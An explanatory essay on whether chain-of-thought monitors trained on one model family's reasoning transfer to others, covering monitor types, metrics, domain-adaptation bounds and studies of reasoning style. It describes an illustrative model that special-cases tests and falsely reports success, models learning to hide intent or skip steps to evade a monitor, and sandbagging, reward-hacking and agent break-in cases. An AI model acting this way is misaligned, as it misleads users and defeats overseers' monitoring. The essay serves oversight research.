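# Do monitors trained on one model family's reasoning transfer to others?

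## Reasoning traces, monitors and what transfer means

Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading the text an AI model writes while working out an answer, to catch misbehaviour or errors that the answer alone would not reveal. Models write far too much for people to read, so developers leave most of the reading to other programs, called monitors. Some monitors are small classifiers trained on labelled examples, which tend to come from a handful of models. Other models write differently, and a model's writing changes with further training. So a monitor that did well on the reasoning of one model family (the models of one developer or training lineage) may or may not do well on another's.

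That worry combines three separate questions: whether the families' reasoning styles differ, whether the monitor relies on those differences, and whether its accuracy falls as a result. Styles can differ a great deal without reducing the accuracy of a monitor that relies on other features.

### What a trace can reveal

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Suppose a programmer asks a model to repair a sorting function that fails its tests. The trace might read: "The merge step breaks on empty lists, and fixing it properly will take a while. The tests only cover three inputs. I'll return the right answer for those three and say the bug is gone." The model then tells the programmer, "Fixed. All tests pass." Someone who saw only the reply and the test results would have no reason to suspect that the bug was still there.

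*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, gave what became the standard explanation of why a model might reveal an intention to misbehave in its reasoning trace. The first reason is necessity. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, information passes upward through a fixed number of layers for each word or word-piece, and it can get from the upper layers back to the lower ones only through the text already written. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to go through the text, which serves as working memory. The second reason is propensity, meaning that models often think out loud even on tasks where they don't need to. Training also helps, because developers of reasoning models have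 mostly rewarded the final answer without rewarding or penalising the trace. A trace can therefore contain things that developers would have penalised in a reply, and researchers had by then collected traces as blunt as "Let's hack".

Neither reason is a guarantee. A model may write down the harmless part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part internally. Korbak and colleagues also called the opportunity fragile. Heavier reinforcement learning could make traces less readable as English, direct training on the trace could make it less honest, and new architectures could let models reason without words altogether. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had already given evidence of the second danger. It described a language model that read other models' traces and caught them exploiting loopholes, and reported that penalising the "bad thoughts" mostly taught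 the models to hide their intent.

Developers now rely on the method more than they did then. In 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concluded that the monitoring it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. Those monitors check reasoning and actions for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and evasion of safeguards. OpenAI is extending them to training runs and evaluations of its frontier models.

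### Three kinds of monitor

The simplest monitor to set up is a prompted one, a general-purpose language model with an instruction describing what to look for. It relies on its general training to interpret reasoning, with no further training on labelled traces, and developers adapt it to a new concern by rewriting the instruction. Most monitors in 2025 were prompted. The drawback is that running a second, comparably capable model over everything the first one writes can double the bill.

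A trained monitor has parameters fitted to labelled traces. The monitor in *OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a current example. It is Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, further trained on 17,812 labelled questions about 8,796 traces, covering eleven concerns from sycophancy and privacy leaks to sabotage. Each question pairs a trace with a written description of what to look for, such as whether the model shifted towards an answer because an authority figure had suggested it. The monitor receives the task, the trace and the description, but never the final answer, and estimates the probability that the description applies. Its parameters therefore depend on both the labels and the prose of the generators, the models that wrote the traces. OwlSight's generators were all DeepSeek models, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, wrote all the traces for nine of the eleven concerns.

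A probe does not read text at all. It is a small classifier that takes as its input the activations of the model under watch, meaning the lists of numbers that the model computes internally for each token (a word or word-piece). Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the plainest version. If token *j* of a text of *n* tokens has the activation vector *x*ⱼ, the probe's raw score is

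(1/*n*) Σⱼ *w* · *x*ⱼ + *b*

where the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training on labelled examples. A standard function then squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. The model has already computed the activations in the course of its normal work, so the probe costs next to nothing to run. (The probes that Kramár and colleagues built look for cyberattack requests in users' prompts, not for bad intentions in reasoning traces, but the construction is the same.)

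The formula also shows why a probe trained on one model won't work unchanged on another. The weights *w* must have as many entries as the activation vector, whose length varies between models. Even when the lengths match, the entries mean different things. For example, two models might each have only two numbers per token, with training having put "this is a lie" on the first number in model A and on the second in model B. A probe with weights (1, 0) would then work on model A but measure something unrelated in model B.

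There are ways round this, at least on a small scale. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) translated activations into relative representations, which describe each input by its similarity to a set of reference inputs instead of by the model's own coordinates. A probe trained on one family's relative representations to detect instructed lies reached a mean AUC of 0.933 on two other families (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The AUC fell to 0.821 when the method of eliciting the lies also changed. The models were small and the lies were about simple facts. Nyoma also warns that every lie in a companion experiment within one model came from the same role-play template, so the probe may have learned the template.

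The top of OwlSight closely resembles a probe, with a single layer of weights over 2,560 activations. But those activations come from the monitor's own base model, which has read the trace as text. A text monitor can therefore take traces from any generator, so it makes sense to ask how well it works on them.

### Scores, thresholds and counts

Most trained monitors and probes score each trace and flag those above a threshold that someone has to choose. The true-positive rate is the share of bad traces that the monitor flags, and the true-negative rate is the share of good traces that it passes. G-mean² is the product of the two rates. The counts below are invented and assume 100 bad traces and 900 good ones.

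| Monitor | Bad traces flagged (of 100) | Good traces passed (of 900) | Accuracy | G-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A, threshold 0.5 | 80 | 810 | 0.89 | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 |
| Monitor A, threshold 0.8 | 40 | 891 | 0.93 | 0.40 × 0.99 = 0.40 |
| Passes everything | 0 | 900 | 0.90 | 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Coin flip | 50 | 450 | 0.50 | 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 |

Raising the threshold increases monitor A's plain accuracy because good traces are nine times as common as bad ones, but the monitor then misses 60 of the 100 bad traces, which lowers its G-mean². A program that passes every trace scores zero on G-mean², even though its plain accuracy is higher than monitor A's at the lower threshold. However, G-mean² doesn't account for how rare bad traces are. At the lower threshold, 90 of monitor A's 170 flags are false alarms. If only one trace in ten thousand were bad, nearly every flag would be false,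 but G-mean² would still be 0.72.

AUC is the chance that a random bad trace scores higher than a random good one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. Suppose three bad traces score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two good ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The bad trace scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Monitor A has the same AUC in both of its rows because only the threshold changed. For the same reason, if a new generator's traces all score a little lower, AUC can stay the same while G-mean² drops sharply.

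So it matters who set the threshold and on what data. Yan and colleagues chose the threshold with the best average of the two rates on held-out traces pooled from all eleven concerns, and kept it when they changed the generator. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs to minimise a weighted sum of errors, in which false alarms on harmless traffic counted most.

OwlSight's G-mean² score, multiplied by 100, averages 69.6 over its eleven concerns when the description names a specific behaviour. The best prompted model in the comparison, the much larger Qwen3.8-Flash, averages 68.3. With broad descriptions such as "privacy leakage", the gap is wider, at 66.8 to 55.1. Such results support training a monitor, since a small trained model can match or beat a large general one on traces resembling its training data.

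Some papers use the name G-mean² for a related measure. Researchers plant a cue in the prompt, such as a hint at an answer, and test whether the monitor notices when the cue changed what the model did. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the name this way and treats the result as a property of the model that wrote the traces. But how monitorable a model is depends on the monitor, as Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Any such score therefore describes a specific pair of model and monitor, and a drop can come from either one.

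### Four changes that share the name "generalization"

When a paper reports that its monitor generalizes, the meaning of that claim depends on what changed between training and test. The mildest change is to test on traces from a new model in a family the monitor was trained on. For example, OwlSight's sabotage test includes traces from DeepSeek-V3.2, while its training data had traces from other DeepSeek models but not that one.

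A new family is a bigger step. Yan and colleagues also ran OwlSight on traces from Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.3-Flash, models from two other developers, and held the descriptions and the threshold fixed. (Families are not always so easy to tell apart. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the main source of OwlSight's training traces, is a Qwen3 model that DeepSeek trained on the reasoning of its own larger R1. Whether Qwen3 would count as a new family for OwlSight is anyone's guess.)

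A probe can also fail to generalize when the task changes but the model stays the same. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on the same model with three deception datasets the probes had not seen. The directions a probe relied on most seemed to encode surface features of its training dataset, and restricting the probe to a few better-chosen directions recovered much of the lost performance.

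Lastly, a developer may train the same model further. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) scores three models before and after additional training, using the same three monitors to read the traces each time. If the scores change, the traces may contain more or less of the evidence, or the new prose may be easier or harder for the monitors to read.

Published tests often make several of these changes at once. The main OwlSight benchmark is meant to test new tasks, but its traces of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) come from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its reward-hacking traces come partly from other Claude models. With specific descriptions, OwlSight scores 96.8 on the sandbagging traces and 18.0 on the reward-hacking ones. Neither figure is much evidence about transfer between families, because the task and the generator changed together.

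Some studies test whether a method for building monitors works on other models, which is different from testing whether a finished monitor transfers. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, includes a check that its training settings hold up across models. Kramár and colleagues likewise tried their probe designs on models other than Gemini. In both cases, each model gets a new probe with its own labelled data, so the results are not evidence that a finished monitor works on another model. Yan and colleagues built versions of OwlSight on Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.2-3B, but this is not evidence of transfer either, because it changed the model the monitor runs on, not the model whose reasoning is monitored.

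### New models and hidden traces

Transfer matters mainly because monitors can't always be refitted to a new model. Refitting takes thousands of labelled traces from that model, and nobody outside the developer has them when the model is released. Traces of misbehaviour are the hardest to collect, because a model that seldom misbehaves produces few of them. Developers also lack current traces during a training run, because the model keeps changing and a monitor fitted to last month's traces is always applied to a somewhat different model.

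Outsiders often cannot get the traces. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Customers can request a summary written by a different model, and on recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 they get an empty field unless they do. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy of summaries on request, and Google also offers summaries of the model's raw thoughts, according to *Gemini thinking*. Unlike the other three companies, DeepSeek returns the chain of thought alongside the answer, according to its *Thinking Mode* page.

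A monitor that reads summaries sees the summariser's style, not the underlying model's. Access to raw traces also affects which models researchers study. Emmons and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, evaluated only models whose internal traces they could obtain: two of their employer's Gemini models and three with openly available weights. Limited access is probably one reason transfer experiments so often use DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM models as generators. Outside researchers cannot use the developers' public services to test a monitor on the raw reasoning of the current Claude or GPT models.

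## How a change of style can make a monitor fail, in theory

A monitor may do worse on a new generator because it misreads the evidence in the traces or because the traces contain less evidence. Only the first is a failure of transfer, and refitting the monitor can fix it. No monitor can make up for evidence that the generator leaves out of its traces.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) express this distinction mathematically in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. Their model has four parts: the prompt *X*, the trace *Z*, the output *O* (the generator's final code or answer) and the label *Y* (for instance, whether the code games its tests). The label depends only on the prompt and the output. The monitor sees the prompt and the trace and has to guess the label.

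### Evidence in the trace

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here the relevant quantity is *I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*), the information that the trace gives about the output once the prompt is known. If it is zero, the trace is useless for monitoring, and the best possible monitor does no better with it than with the prompt alone. So some mutual information is necessary. It isn't sufficient, because it splits into two parts:

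*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) + *I*(*O*; *Z* | *Y*, *X*)

Only *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) is information about the label. The other part is everything else the trace reveals about the output. Suppose the model repairing the sorting function writes, "I'll use a merge sort with a helper called merge_lists." A reader learns a good deal about the coming code from that sentence, but nothing about whether the code will special-case the three test inputs.

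Anwar and colleagues also calculated how much information about the label a monitor needs to reach a given accuracy. For a yes-or-no label, when both answers are equally likely given the prompt, the monitor needs at least 0.119 bits from the trace to be right 70% of the time, 0.531 bits for 90% and 0.919 bits for 99%. A generator whose traces carry slightly less information about the label can therefore prevent any monitor, trained or prompted, from reaching very high accuracy.

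### Two ways to misread it

Those limits apply to an ideal monitor, which knows exactly how likely each output is after each trace. A real monitor has to approximate these probabilities. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) says the information has to survive "in a form the monitor can use". Anwar and colleagues divide monitoring into two steps, predicting the output from the trace and then judging that output, and define an error for each.

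The information gap is the average mismatch between what the generator does after a trace and what the monitor predicts it will do. The elicitation error is the average mismatch between the correct judgement of an output and the monitor's judgement of it. (The measure of mismatch in both cases is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree.) Compared with the ideal monitor, the real one loses at most

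√(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))

in accuracy. Take a trace that reads, "The tests only cover three inputs, so those are the ones that matter." A monitor that expects an honest, general repair to follow has mispredicted the output, which adds to the information gap. A monitor that foresees the three special cases but regards them as acceptable code has made an elicitation error.

Unfamiliar prose from a new generator can enlarge the information gap directly, because the generator's behaviour has changed and the monitor's predictions haven't. Elicitation error depends less on style. Special-casing the tests is cheating whichever model does it, so the correct judgement stays the same. But the error is an average over the outputs the generator actually produces, so it grows if the new model cheats in ways the monitor judges badly.

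Anwar and colleagues deliberately produced a misreading of this sort in one experiment. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to solve simple equations while making a monitor predict that the model would get them wrong. The model learned to leave steps out of its trace and do them internally. It still solved almost 60% of the equations, though the monitor predicted failure nearly every time. Because the training rewarded evasion, the result doesn't measure the gap between two ordinary model families.

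The information gap vanishes if the monitor uses the generator's own predictions of what it will do next, and refitting the monitor on that generator's traces and outputs shrinks the gap. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for now, since current models are poor at reasoning in a code that others can't read. That is plausible if the monitor is a capable language model. But a small classifier fitted to one family's prose has learned much less, so the expectation may well be wrong for it.

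The square-root formula gives only an upper bound on the loss. A monitor may have a large information gap because it mispredicts every variable name in the coming code, yet still judge every trace correctly. The framework assumes that the label is a property of the output, so it is less clear whether the framework covers properties of the model itself, such as whether the model has detected that it is being tested.

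### Which traces occur, and what they imply

Generators may differ only in which traces they write, which machine-learning researchers call covariate shift. They may also differ in what a given trace implies about their behaviour, which is called concept shift. For example, suppose a crude monitor is meant to detect traces that contain a mistake, corrected or not, and flags every trace containing the word "wait". The table gives invented counts for 1,000 traces from each of three generators.

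| Generator | Traces with "wait" | Mistakes among them | Traces without "wait" | Mistakes among them | G-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: writes "wait" only when it has found an error | 200 | 200 | 800 | 40 | 0.83 |
| B: uses "wait" as A does, but errs more often | 500 | 500 | 500 | 25 | 0.95 |
| C: writes "wait" out of habit | 900 | 216 | 100 | 24 | 0.09 |

A and B differ only in how often "wait" appears. In both, every trace with "wait" contains a mistake, as do 5% of the traces without it. The monitor does better on B than on A. C makes as many mistakes as A, 240, but 24% of its traces contain one whether or not "wait" appears. The monitor flags 90% of C's traces that contain mistakes and 90% of those that don't.

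Covariate shift can also make a monitor fail. If B marked its errors with "hmm, that's off", a phrase that A hardly ever used, a monitor fitted to A's traces would have had little chance to learn the phrase, even though it would mean the same thing from either model. More varied training data would fix that, but it would not fix the problem with C if the monitor looks only at "wait", because the same word calls for different verdicts depending on which model wrote it. The monitor would have to use other evidence, or recognise C's style and discount the word.

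How much concept shift is possible depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. The text of a trace determines whether a line of arithmetic is wrong, so two identical traces must have the same label, and only what shortcuts such as the word "wait" indicate can change. Concept shift has more room when the monitor must predict whether a model will go on to game its tests, because two models could write the same trace and then behave differently.

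### When a new threshold is enough

A change of generator can either move a monitor's scores or make good and bad traces harder to separate. Suppose good traces score around 0 and bad ones around 2, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 1.

| Case | Mean score, good | Mean score, bad | Threshold | G-mean² | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
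| Every score rises by 1, old threshold | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Every score rises by 1, new threshold | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Gap between means halves, old threshold | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Gap between means halves, best threshold | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.76 |

On the original generator, the threshold is one standard deviation from each mean, so the monitor flags 84% of bad traces and passes 84% of good ones, giving a G-mean² of 0.84 × 0.84 = 0.71. If a new generator raises every score by 1, perhaps because its prose sounds a little more suspicious, the monitor flags 98% of bad traces but passes only half of the good ones, and G-mean² falls to 0.49. The ranking of the traces hasn't changed, so AUC stays at 0.92, and moving the threshold to 2 restores G-mean² to 0.71.

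A developer could make that repair by setting the threshold so that 84% of the new generator's good traces score below it, and good traces are easy to get. But this is only certain to restore the true-negative rate. To check that the scores of bad traces have shifted by the same amount as those of good traces, the developer also needs some bad traces.

If the gap between the means halves instead, no threshold works well. The best one, midway between the means, flags 69% of bad traces and passes 69% of good ones, for a G-mean² of 0.48. AUC drops to 0.76 because the monitor now ranks many good traces above bad ones.

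Reliance on a surface cue can cause this loss. Suppose one point of the original two-point gap came from what the traces meant, and the other from a phrase that appeared in all the bad traces and none of the good ones. A generator that puts the phrase in every trace has means of 1 and 2, and one that never uses it has means of 0 and 1, so the gap is halved either way. At the old threshold, G-mean² is 0.42 for this monitor and 0.49 for the one that needs only a new threshold. Those values would look much alike in a table of results, so the AUC is needed to show that this monitor needs new training instead.

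### A bound on the error

Could a developer predict the damage before anyone has labelled the new traces? The standard theoretical answer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, who studied classifiers trained on one source of data and used on another. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of traces grows, their bound is

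error on new traces ≤ error on old traces + ½*d* + λ

where error means the share of wrong verdicts. The distance *d* depends on the class of monitors under consideration, for example all linear classifiers over word counts. Take any two monitors in the class and compare how often they disagree on the old traces with how often they disagree on the new ones. The largest such difference, over all pairs, is ½*d*. The last term, λ, is the sum of the old and new errors of whichever monitor in the class has the smallest sum. Ben-David and colleagues call it the ideal joint hypothesis.

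The bound comes from adding three inequalities. On the new traces, a monitor's error is at most the ideal monitor's error plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½*d* higher on the new traces than on the old ones. On the old traces, that rate is at most the sum of the two monitors' errors on those traces.

*KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) explains that the distance captures differences in which inputs occur, and λ captures differences in how they should be labelled. The generators in the "wait" example differ in both ways. Suppose the class contains only monitors that check whether the word is present. A monitor that flags "wait" has an error of 0.04 on A.

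| New generator | ½*d* | λ | Bound | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.30 | 0.065 | 0.405 | 0.025 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.48 | 1.22 | 0.708 |

For B, λ is small because flagging "wait" works on both generators. For C, λ is large because the best single monitor for A and C together flags nothing. The bound holds in both cases, but it is sixteen times the true error for B, and for C it exceeds 1, the maximum possible error.

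Nobody can calculate λ without labelled traces from the new generator, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of those wouldn't need to adapt the old classifier. They ignored the term in their own experiments because they had reason to think it small. The distance is easier, since it needs no labels. Four years earlier, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, had estimated it by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart. The proxy distance is

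2 × (1 − 2 × error)

where the error is that classifier's. Guessing at random gives a distance of 0 and perfect separation gives 2. A classifier that identifies the right model family 90% of the time has an error of 0.1, so the distance is 1.6.

Half of 1.6 is 0.8. Even if the monitor made no errors on the old traces and λ were zero, the bound would then promise only that its error on the new ones is no more than 80%, and a coin flip has an error of 50%. In fact the promise is worthless in this sense as soon as the classifier can tell the families apart more than 75% of the time. The true position is worse still, because the proxy tends to underestimate *d*. (The classifier has to be of the same kind as the monitor, though. A powerful style detector may pick up differences that a simple monitor cannot see, and those don't count towards the monitor's *d*.)

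### Why a weak guarantee is not a prediction of failure

When the distance is large, we can't infer from the old traces how the monitor will behave on the new ones. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) give an example of this in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. Applied to monitors, it treats each trace as a single number. The old generator's traces lie between −1 and 0, and the bad ones are above −½. The new generator's traces lie between 1 and 2, and the bad ones are below 1½.

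These generators are easy to tell apart, so the proxy distance is 2, its maximum. The rule "flag everything between −½ and 1½" makes no mistakes on either generator's traces. The rule "flag everything above −½" is also perfect on the old traces, but it flags all the new ones and is wrong about half of them. Training on the old traces gives no reason to prefer either rule. Whether the monitor transfers depends on which one training happens to find, and the distance is the same in either case.

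Training monitors on features that hide which model wrote the trace can reduce the distance, but the same example shows how this can backfire. If we add 1 to every old number and subtract 1 from every new one, both sets of traces are spread identically between 0 and 1, so the distance is zero. But bad traces are now above ½ for the old generator and below ½ for the new one. Every rule's two errors therefore add up to exactly 1, so λ rises to 1, and a monitor that is perfect on the old traces is wrong about every new one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a recent work on deep-learning theory, likewise cautions that removing all information about the source is not always desirable.

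Experiments on ordinary text also show that a smaller distance does not guarantee a lower error. In their earlier paper, Ben-David and colleagues trained a program to label words as nouns, verbs and so on in financial news, then tested it on biomedical abstracts. With the original features, the proxy distance was 1.796, close to the maximum, and the program mislabelled 25.3% of words. Random combinations of the features cut the distance to 0.223 but raised the error to 56.1%, because they also destroyed much of the grammatical information. Features designed to link the two vocabularies gave almost the same distance, 0.211, but an error of 21.6%.

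In *Marginalized Denoising Autoencoders for Domain Adaptation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2012) trained classifiers to tell favourable from unfavourable Amazon reviews of one type of product and tested them on another. Their new features lowered the average error over 380 pairs of product types from 13.9% to 10.3%, even though the features also made the product types easier to tell apart. They suggest that richer features help both with classifying reviews and with distinguishing product types.

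The distance still has some support as a rough warning. In the 2010 paper, Ben-David and colleagues found that classifiers trained on more distant types of product made more errors on reviews of clothing. But the numbers the distance puts into the bound are usually far too large to serve as forecasts.

In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) proved a similar theorem about detectors that judge whether a reasoning trace reflects the computation behind the answer. Rewording or translating a trace shouldn't change the verdict. They proved that a detector relying on features sensitive to such changes must sometimes reverse its verdict, at a rate that can't be inferred from its accuracy on familiar traces. The theorem doesn't give this rate, so they measured it on 14,996 traces. They had predicted that the changes would account for reversals in more than 25% of cases, but found 5% for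 an existing detector and 7.4% for their own. Even so, the existing detectors all lost at least 0.15 of AUC in tests of transfer. More than 80% of the instability came from random variation between repeated runs, which someone comparing two model families could easily mistake for an effect of style.

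## Corpus studies of how reasoning style differs between models

Several groups have collected thousands of reasoning traces to measure whether style differs between models. In *ReasonOps*, Lee, Queen and Zou (2026) gathered 44,662 traces from 12 reasoning models in six families (Qwen, DeepSeek, Claude, Grok, Nemotron and Kimi) on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, code and general reasoning. They used these traces to identify which model wrote a trace and to predict whether its answer was right. The identification results are good evidence that styles differ. The correctness predictor is in effect a monitor for errors, but its score is much harder to interpret.

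### Seven moves from three-word openings

Lee and colleagues first collected the opening three words of every sentence, such as "let me check". They kept an opening if it appeared in at least 100 traces from at least three benchmarks, and if all three words were among the 2,000 most common in the collection. The word-frequency requirement removed phrases like "the double bond", which is frequent in chemistry problems but is unrelated to how a model reasons. That left 5,464 openings, all in English.

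A small language model then converted each opening into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings got similar numbers, and a standard clustering algorithm grouped the openings whose numbers were close. Researchers have to choose the number of groups themselves. Lee and colleagues tried six to eleven and settled on seven, the number at which the groups agreed best with a Claude model's labels for passages it had not seen before.

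| Move | Typical openings | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating | "let me think", "let me check" | Starts a new operation |
| Grounding | "I need to", "looking at" | Returns to the given facts |
| Constraining | "we need to", "so we need" | States a condition to be met |
| Inferring | "so the answer", "yes" | Draws a conclusion |
| Hypothesizing | "so perhaps", "alternatively perhaps" | Tries out a possibility |
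| Qualifying | "hmm", "but the problem" | Raises a complication |
| Backtracking | "wait", "wait no" | Signals a possible error |

A program annotates a new trace by splitting it wherever a sentence begins with a listed opening, then labeling each piece with the move listed for that opening. The labels are only approximate. In the paper's worked example, the program labels "Therefore, the only integer roots are 1 and −2" as qualifying, though the sentence states a conclusion. When three language models sorted 350 passages using the descriptions of the moves, they agreed with the program on 70–76% of them, compared with 14% expected by chance.

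Every model makes all seven moves, but in different proportions. The Kimi models do a lot of constraining, the Claude models and Grok-3-Mini do a lot of grounding, and the Qwen models have almost identical profiles. (None of the filters requires several models to use an opening, so the list can include phrases that only one model favours.)

The opening of a backtracking passage, such as "wait", is also a poor guide to how much the model is about to change. Lee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge 1,294 backtracking passages from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In 85.4% of them the model re-checked a single calculation or fact and kept its method, in 12.8% it reopened one case or branch, and in only 1.6% it abandoned its strategy. These figures come from one judge on one benchmark, but a monitor that treated "wait" as a sign that the whole approach had failed would be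 wrong about nearly all of these passages.

### Telling the models apart

For identification, Lee and colleagues trained a classifier of 400 small decision trees. Its input includes 117 numbers that summarise the sequence of moves: how often each occurs in the whole trace and in each quarter of it, which moves follow which, and how long a model keeps repeating the same one. It also includes TF-IDF weights (word counts adjusted for rarity) for up to 8,000 words in the opening phrases. They trained the classifier on four fifths of the problems and tested it on the rest, rotating until every problem had been in the test set.

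The classifier identified the correct model for 79.9% of traces, against 8.3% by chance. Its AUC for separating each model from the other eleven averaged 0.987. Because the classifier used both words and moves as input, these results don't show how much the moves contribute beyond the words.

Most of the classifier's errors were between models in the same family. It mistook Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for each other in 21–26% of cases. The largest confusion was between R1-Distill-Llama-70B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, with 41% of the Llama model's traces attributed to the Qwen model and 29% of the Qwen model's traces attributed to the Llama model. Their base models came from different developers, Meta and Alibaba, but DeepSeek trained both on the output of its R1 model. Confusion between unrelated families was rare, so the proxy distance between them is presumably close to its maximum.

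Lee and colleagues describe all their traces as raw, but the Claude traces may have been summaries, which are all that Anthropic now offers. If so, the classifier partly learned to recognise the summariser.

Models can be identified from their ordinary responses as well as their reasoning. *READER* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) identified which of 100 models had produced ordinary responses with 50.4% accuracy from a single response and 96.2% from a hundred.

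### Differences put into words

Counts of opening phrases can separate two models without explaining what either does differently. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, had a language model describe the differences. Their method, the LLM-proposed Open Taxonomy (LOT), compares two models at a time and works as a loop:

1. An annotator, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, reads one trace from each model on the same question and lists the features that distinguish them. It sees only code names such as "Omelet", so it can't draw on what it knows about the models.
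2. The annotator marks those features in traces from other questions, which turns each trace into a list of numbers. The numbers record either whether a feature occurs or how often.
3. A logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the results, learns to predict which model wrote a trace.
4. When the regression gets a new pair wrong, the annotator reads that pair and proposes features that the list lacked. It then annotates another 40 pairs with the longer list, and the regression is fitted again.

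The loop normally stops after 20 consecutive rounds without a new feature. Chen and colleagues ran it on 24,444 traces from 12 open models, covering mathematics, science and code. For pairs that differed substantially in size, base model or specialism, it identified the right model 80–100% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was lower for models closer in size and for those with a shared base, such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which both descend from Qwen models.

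On the hardest science and mathematics questions, knowing which features occurred was often not enough to tell apart even models with different bases, but counting how often they occurred helped a good deal. This fits the ReasonOps finding that models share a repertoire and differ in how much they use each part.

Some of the differences are odd. Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning, whose reasoning training used only coding tasks, wrote Python functions to solve 20% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics questions. Qwen3-8B used code-based reasoning on 2%, and only to interpret diagrams that the question gave as code. The smaller Qwen3 models tended to get stuck evaluating the same information repeatedly. Phi-4-reasoning-plus spent many steps checking that its answer would be in the required format. Chen and colleagues suggest it does this because a model earns a reward in training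 only if a program can extract its answer. A monitor trained on another family might mistake this habit for an attempt to game the grader, but Chen and colleagues did not test any monitors.

Models can also reason in different styles and still score equally well. Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B both answered about 98% of one set of code questions correctly, but Qwen3-14B spent more of its steps running the code on example inputs, while QwQ-32B spent more working out what each parameter contributed to the output.

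Some differences, however, affect the answer. Chen and colleagues had small Qwen3 models summarise their own traces, add steps associated with correct answers, remove steps associated with wrong ones, and expand the result into a full trace again. Accuracy on GPQA rose by 3.3–5.7% for three of the four models. The fourth, Qwen3-1.7B, lost more from the summarising than it gained from the edits. The edits changed the substance of the reasoning as well as its style, so a monitor that relies on such features may be using something that matters to the answer.

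LOT's lists of features aren't complete, because the loop stops once it can distinguish the two models. They are fairly stable, though. In a check on one pair of models, five runs with different random seeds converged on similar features. LOT can't show why two models differ, since most of the pairs differ in several ways.

### Style follows the training data

The history of a single word gives better evidence about causes. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced "wait" through 120 models and training checkpoints. Researchers had often credited reinforcement learning with teaching models to write it. Yet of 18 models that went straight into reinforcement learning from a base that lacked the word, only one took it up. Of 14 models that developers fine-tuned on reasoning traces from such a base, 13 did. (The exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, favours "but" and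 "perhaps".)

Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B were both trained from the base model Qwen2.5-32B. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, trained with reinforcement learning alone, solves 91.4% of MATH-500 and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, fine-tuned on R1's traces, solves 89.5% and writes "wait" 3.25 times per thousand tokens. If a monitor used the word as a cue, that cue would be common in one model's reasoning and almost absent from the other's, despite their shared base and similar ability.

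Kou and colleagues also examined what "wait" signals. They gave versions of OLMo-3, an open model, the start of a solution that was either correct or contained one planted arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait" or a similar marker followed within two sentences. Reinforcement learning had raised the model's use of "wait" from about 5 to 12.7 per thousand tokens. It had also made the markers more sensitive to errors but more liberal, meaning they appeared more readily whether or not there was an error. This is a mild case of concept shift within a single model's training.

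A model fine-tuned on another model's traces picks up enough of that model's style to identify it as the teacher. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied seven models known to have learned from R1's output. For each one, it measured how much more probability the model gave to a candidate teacher's text than its base model did. R1 ranked first among ten candidates for all seven models, but for none of them when the test used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning.

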